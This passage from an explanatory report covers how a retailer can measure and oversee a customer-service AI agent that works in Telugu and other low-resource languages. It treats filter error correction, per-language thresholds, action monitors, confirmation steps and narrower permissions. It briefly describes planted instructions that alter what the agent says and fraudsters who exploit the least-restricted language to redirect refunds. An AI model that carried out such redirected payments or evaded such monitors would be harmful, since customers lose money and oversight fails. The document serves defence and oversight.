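Once the retailer has measured its filter, it can estimate how much harm there really is. The number of flags is misleading by itself, because it includes harmless conversations and leaves out missed ones. Let $\theta$ be the true share of harmful conversations. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that the filter correctly leaves alone, or one minus the false-positive rate. The share of conversations flagged is then

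$$\text{flag rate} = \text{recall} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{flag rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for AI judges. Suppose the filter flags 5% of Telugu conversations, with a specificity of 0.97 and a recall of 0.6. Then

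$$\theta = \frac{0.05 + 0.97 - 1}{0.6 + 0.97 - 1} = \frac{0.02}{0.57} = 3.5\%$$

If the retailer had measured recall only in English, where it was 0.9, it would have divided by 0.87 and got 2.3%, or 230 harmful conversations in 10,000 instead of 351. Its estimate of how many harmful conversations got past the filter would have been much further off, at 23 instead of about 140.

Errors in specificity can matter even more. If specificity is really 0.96 rather than the measured 0.97, the estimate falls from 3.5% to 1.8%. At 0.95 it falls to zero, because false alarms would account for every flag. Dobi and colleagues give a more extreme example. When one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong. Operators therefore need to test many harmless conversations, which are easy to find. With 300, a measured specificity of 0.97 is uncertain by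 about 2 percentage points either way, which is far too much here. With 2,000, the uncertainty is less than 1 point.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates recall and specificity from cases that both people and the judge have labelled. It also says that evaluations typically report a single figure with no confidence interval. The interval matters most for inaccurate filters, because the correction divides by recall plus specificity minus 1 and, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), becomes unstable when that denominator is small. If recall is 0.2 and specificity is 0.9, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of 1 percentage point in the flag rate changes the corrected rate by 10 points.

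The formula also gives an impossible, negative result when the flag rate is below the false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, set such results to zero. The coffee brand's gate had a worse problem because it flagged nothing, so Zhang, Wang and Lei had no signal to correct.

The correction also assumes that the filter makes errors at the same rate in the test as in real use. The English recall therefore can't be used for Telugu, and planted cases can violate the assumption too. If they are easier to spot than real frauds, the measured recall will be too high and the estimate of harm too low. Dobi and colleagues reduce this risk by measuring errors on cases drawn in the same way as the main sample. The retailer could compare its recall on planted cases with its recall on the real harmful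 conversations that the audit found, though the second figure will be imprecise.

### Thresholds and rules that need no reading

If the audit finds that the Telugu filter catches 60% of harmful conversations, the easiest response is to give Telugu its own threshold. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) examined how one fixed threshold performed in 51 language versions of the same items. It found gaps between languages, and translating the inputs reduced them. It also describes an experiment by Vangala and Navya on news and sentiment in African languages. Their classifier returned a set of possible labels that was supposed to include the right one 90% of the time. With one threshold for all the languages, it met the target on average but reached only 77.5% in Somali. Separate thresholds restored the 90% rate and needed only 100 to 200 labelled examples per language.

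These tasks are easier to label than fraud. A new threshold helps only if the filter still ranks harmful Telugu messages above harmless ones. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) advises operators to budget for human review in each language based on how many cases the system passes to people. If that number is high, the paper recommends collecting more training data instead of lowering the standard. It also notes that separate thresholds depend on language identification, which is less reliable in low-resource languages.

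Rules about actions avoid much of this difficulty because they don't depend on understanding the conversation. The retailer could allow refunds only to the account that paid for the order, never for more than the purchase price, and only once per order. Any of its reviewers can check these rules, whatever language the customer uses. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested small pieces of code that inspected an agent's tool calls and the database before each action. On a benchmark of tasks with company policies, blocking forbidden actions made agents succeed more often. In the paper's example, the blocked action would have corrupted the records beyond repair and ruined the rest of the task.

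*LEANGUARD* (2026) goes further and proves what such a monitor guarantees. The monitor lets a tool call through only if some permission covers it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and the check itself ran without error. The agent can't carry out an action the policy forbids, as long as the monitor has accurate records and every important call passes through it. The proof can't show that the retailer wrote the right policy. If the policy allows refunds to any account, the monitor will follow it and approve the payment to the repairer.

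Language can still affect fixed rules through the data they check. A rule that compares names will block honest refunds when the order and the bank use different scripts, so comparing account numbers is safer. Fixed rules also make other mistakes. In the phone-task test, the kappa between human labels and the whole automatic checker was only 0.71 to 0.73 in English, compared with at least 0.93 on the cases that the AI judge decided, which suggests that the fixed rules caused much of the disagreement. Such rules also cannot catch harm that consists only of words, such as dangerous medical advice.

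### Confirmation and narrower permissions

Before sending money, the agent could ask the customer to confirm the amount and the payee. In the refund case, the customer is the only person who certainly reads Telugu. Asking "Pay 4,000 rupees to the repairer's account?" would probably have stopped the payment. This check would not help when the customer is committing the fraud.

The confirmation step also needs testing. The defects that reviewers verified in the coffee study included failures at this step. The agent could place an order without clear confirmation, or fail to place one the customer had confirmed. A customer might ask two questions about caffeine and then write "just confirm my order", and the agent could lose track of which order they meant. Another customer with milk drinks in the cart might mention a new dairy allergy and ask to confirm anyway.

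Zhang, Wang and Lei found that their judge was worst at catching faults like these, which depend on several turns of the conversation. The retailer can avoid some of them by having the payment system, instead of the agent, ask the customer to confirm. The system could show a button and a Telugu sentence written in advance by a Telugu speaker, and fill in the amount and the account holder's name from the payment order. A planted instruction could then change what the agent says but not the confirmation the customer sees.

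The retailer can also give the agent fewer powers in languages where oversight is weak. In Telugu, the agent might answer questions, look up orders and prepare refunds, while a person approves each payment. Or it might pay refunds of up to 500 rupees by itself. That limit would reduce the loss from a missed theft from 4,000 rupees to 500, even if the filter caught no more thefts.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests sorting languages into three tiers to decide how thoroughly a developer tests each one. The Forum doesn't use the tiers to set what an agent may do in each language, but that would be a reasonable extension. The argument for it is that it would limit the damage an agent could do, though no experiment has measured how much harm it prevents across languages.

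If an agent's permissions depend on language, the retailer needs a safe way to decide which language applies. If it goes by the customer's first message, someone can write in English and attach a report in Telugu. The agent should instead get the permissions set for the least well-overseen language anywhere in the trajectory. The Forum recommends testing for deliberate attacks in more languages than ordinary use would justify, because attackers can pick any language. For example, if the retailer restricts the agent in Telugu but not in Kannada, a fraudster can use Kannada.

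### Paying people who know the language

Local experts can explain that a phrase is a threat or that a new kind of fraud is spreading, which rules and thresholds can't do. In Myanmar, Facebook relied on civil society groups for this without giving them a formal role, and their warnings often had no effect. A better arrangement would be to pay partners for their time, set a deadline for replies and name an employee who can act on their reports. Partners should also be able to choose some of the test cases, since they may know of harms the retailer has never heard of.

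Outside auditors will see private conversations. The Forum warns that sensitive material can leak through translators, translation services and annotation platforms. The retailer could replace each account number with a code before sending a conversation out, using the same code wherever the number appears. The auditors could then see that the payee changed without learning anyone's bank details.

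For languages that few of its customers speak, the retailer could share auditors and test cases with other companies. The Forum describes government AI safety institutes as natural partners for developers, because they can bring together native speakers with the right expertise. The institutes, the Forum and the judge survey base their recommendations on experience of running and reviewing tests, but none of them measured how much more harm an operator catches by following the recommendations. The best evidence for native-speaker audits is that they keep finding errors that automated checks missed.

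### When limits shut people out

Restrictions also harm the people they are supposed to protect. Telugu speakers may need the agent more than English speakers do, because the retailer has so few employees who can help them in their own language. If the agent can't pay refunds in Telugu, Telugu speakers have to wait for someone to come to work to get refunds that English speakers get within minutes. Some will try to manage in English, and others will go to a competitor with no limits and no audit. If the retailer withdraws the Telugu service altogether, it loses the conversations from which it could have learned to oversee the agent in Telugu.

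But the same customers are harmed when oversight fails. A customer who can ask for a refund in Telugu gains little if the refund goes to the repairer. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) points out that a system with thresholds tested only in English makes less reliable decisions for speakers of low-resource languages, with no sign that this is happening, so those speakers can't weigh the risk.

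This is a good argument for limiting payments, which leaves the rest of the service in place. It is a weaker argument for withdrawing the service, because customers might then have only a Telugu-speaking employee on weekdays, or nobody. It also doesn't justify restricting every language except English by default, since Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that some models give unsafe answers most often in English. An operator may still be better at noticing unsafe answers in English, so it has to measure both how often they occur and how often it notices them in each language before it decides who gets the restricted version.

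Withholding the service makes most sense when the harm would be severe and irreversible, and no rule can block it without blocking the conversation too. A chatbot that gives medical advice in a language nobody at the company reads could be such a case. Even then, the company shouldn't simply turn away a user who says they want to die. It can keep a short message in that language, written by a person, with a helpline that has confirmed it can answer.

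If the retailer restricts the agent in Telugu, it should tell customers so in Telugu and decide in advance what would lift the restriction. It might allow automatic refunds once the system stops at least 285 of 300 planted thefts and delays no more than 3% of honest refunds. The retailer also needs a date for the next test and money to pay the auditors, or the restriction will become permanent through neglect. It has to repeat the test whenever it changes the agent's model, the filter or the translation system, because the old result came from a different system.
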